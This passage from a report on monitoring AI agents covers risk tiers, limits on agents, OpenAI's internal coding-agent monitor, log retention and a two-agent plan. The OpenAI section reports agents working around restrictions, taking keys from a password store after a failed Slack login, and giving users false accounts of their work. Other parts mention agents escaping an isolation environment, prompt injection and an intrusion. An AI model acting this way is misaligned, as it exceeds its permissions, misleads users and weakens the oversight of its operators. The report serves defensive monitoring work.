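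### Collecting by risk

In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen argued that companies should decide what to monitor based on the harm an agent could do, and complained that companies now usually decide based on engineering budgets. They want companies to record selected events instead of every reasoning step and tool call, and to monitor high-stakes agents most heavily. An agent that checks loan applications for compliance would be monitored far more closely than one that summarises meetings.

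Monitoring riskier agents more closely is sensible because reviewers' time is limited, but risk is hard to judge in advance. An agent that summarizes meetings can be exposed to sensitive information if someone discusses layoffs or pastes a password into the chat. Permissions also change over time, and an attacker who knows about the tiers may start with the least-monitored agent. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations that OpenAI had left out of its reasoning monitors, although they were among the company's riskiest workloads.

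Operators can reduce this problem by classifying agents by what they can do rather than what they usually do. An agent belongs in a higher tier if it can send data outside the company, run programs, move money or change permissions, especially if it also reads text written by outsiders. A new tool or permission should change the tier automatically. Many agents may end up in the higher tiers. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

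They also propose a shared format for traces, so that the same monitoring works across the industry. It would record which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with rules on privacy, access and retention built in from the start. The experiments above suggest that these fields are not enough. Zhu and Pu's models could not find the cause of a fault without a record of the agent's decision, and the monitor in Shah and Kathrotia's tests needed records of approvals to avoid false alarms. A shared format that omitted decisions and approvals would make logs from different products easier to combine but leave the same gaps in all of them.

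### Limits on the agent

A stronger objection is that companies should instead put the effort into limiting what agents can do. If the invoice agent can email only the finance manager, an injected instruction can't make it email the invoices to a stranger. In the million-session example, a limit that prevents five of the ten bad sessions helps far more than raising detection from 95% to 99%. The limit also acts before any harm is done, while an alarm may come after the data has gone.

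Many operators have not yet set fairly simple limits. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for their agents, which found that 84–96% of the security rules had no control in the harness to enforce them. They also cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three could restrict which tools an agent used, but none checked the arguments of each call by default, so an agent with permission to send email could send it to anyone.

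Srikumar and Nguyen reply that relying on limits alone means assuming someone can predict the failure. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Limits can also block legitimate work, and staff who run into them tend to ask for exceptions.

If an operator can identify a specific harm and block it easily, they should do so before relying on telemetry. Telemetry is then most useful for monitoring the actions that remain allowed and checking that the block works.

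### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI has released figures on a monitor that reads almost everything its employees' coding agents do. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a version of GPT-5.4 reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the full conversation, the reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. Staff see only the sessions it flags.

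The system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, or about seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity. If the total was 20 million, one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. A monitor that flagged 0.1% of the same sessions would have produced 20,000 alerts.

The system depends on severity levels to keep the number of alerts this low. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an article on AiNews.com, lists three kinds of behaviour that OpenAI calls common, by which it means under 1% of traffic: working around restrictions, giving users false accounts of what the agent had done, and hiding doubts. In one session, an agent that couldn't log in to Slack took keys from the computer's password store instead. OpenAI put attempts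 to send data to unapproved services in a rarer and more severe class.

OpenAI doesn't yet know how many bad sessions the monitor misses. The monitor flagged every case employees reported, which is encouraging, but employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour. It also scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways. A low alert rate could mean the agents rarely misbehave or the monitor isn't sensitive enough.

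Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, that could be up to 20,000. Those sessions were probably not typical, since unusual work tends to need unusual setups. If they had been, only about one would have triggered a moderate alert. The 0.1% figure seems to cover only the coding deployments, not evaluations such as those behind the Hugging Face incident. An operator should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of agent, including unmonitored ones.

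The programme shows that one company, OpenAI, could read nearly everything and still give reviewers a manageable number of alerts. OpenAI has not published results with the reasoning or the tool data removed, so it is unclear how much of the telemetry the monitor needed.

### How long to keep the records

Records are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers the intrusion. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the median intrusion it investigated in 2024 was discovered after 11 days. A 30-day log would have covered the whole intrusion in more than half of those cases. But some intrusions go undiscovered for much longer. Attackers entered the software company SolarWinds in September 2019, and the company learned of it about 15 months later, in December 2020.

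These were intrusions into ordinary computer systems, and there may not yet be enough cases involving agents to calculate a reliable median. At OpenAI, a team saw an agent on the unauthorised message board around May 26, but the company didn't connect the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, 55 days later. If OpenAI had deleted agents' records after 30 days, it would have lost the records of the May sighting by June 25, two days before the port sweep.

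Privacy and the legal limits described in the previous section are much better reasons to delete text early than storage cost, which is rarely a good reason. In the earlier cost example, keeping a full year of new text in plain storage would cost about $58 a month. An operator can keep text for weeks or months, and identifiers, permission changes and hashes for a year or more.

Agents' memories need a different retention rule. If an agent saves a supplier's new bank details in January and uses them in September, an investigator needs to know where they came from. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the parts of a session that produced a memory for as long as the memory exists. An operator who wants to delete the text sooner can delete the memory with it, so that the agent doesn't keep acting on information whose origin nobody can check.

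An alert should also suspend deletion of related records, such as those from other sessions with the same agent, credentials or outside address. Otherwise, the oldest evidence could disappear while staff are still deciding whether the alert is real.

### A plan for two agents

Suppose a company runs a meeting-notes agent for 10,000 short sessions a day and a payments agent for 500 long ones. The notes agent reads a transcript and writes a summary to one folder. The payments agent reads suppliers' invoices and schedules payments. The periods and thresholds below are judgements that the company would have to adjust to its legal duties and the results of staged attacks.

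| | Meeting-notes agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | One folder, no outside messages, no shell | Known bank accounts only; a person approves new accounts and large sums |
| Records of every session | The minimum set proposed earlier | The minimum set, plus prompts, tool results, available reasoning and what each approver saw |
| Independent source | The file service's audit log | The bank's and mail service's audit logs |
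| Automatic checks | Fixed rules for refused calls, new destinations and changed permissions | The same rules, plus a model that reads flagged sessions and every change to a supplier's bank details |
| Expected false alarms | 1 in 10,000 sessions, or 1 a day | 1 in 100 sessions, or 5 a day |
| Text kept | All for 3 days, then flagged sessions and a random 1% for 30 days | All for 180 days, with restricted access |
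| Other records kept | 90 days | 1 year |

The payments agent's false-alarm rate is 100 times the notes agent's, but reviewing its alarms takes only 50 minutes a day, compared with 10 for the notes agent. That is reasonable because one wrong payment could cost far more than the reviewers' time. If the company used the 1-in-100 rate for both agents, the notes agent would produce 100 false alarms a day, or almost 17 hours of review.

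The two agents together need about 120 gigabytes of storage, assuming 20,000 tokens and 30 records per notes session and 200,000 tokens and 300 records per payments session. That costs less than $3 a month at the plain-storage price used earlier, so the reason for the notes agent's shorter retention is to protect the people in the meetings rather than to save money.

If someone gives the notes agent permission to email its summaries to guests, the company should move it to the higher tier before it sends any. The agent would then be reading text that outsiders can influence and sending data to them, and three days of stored text would not be enough to investigate a leak that a guest reports a month later.
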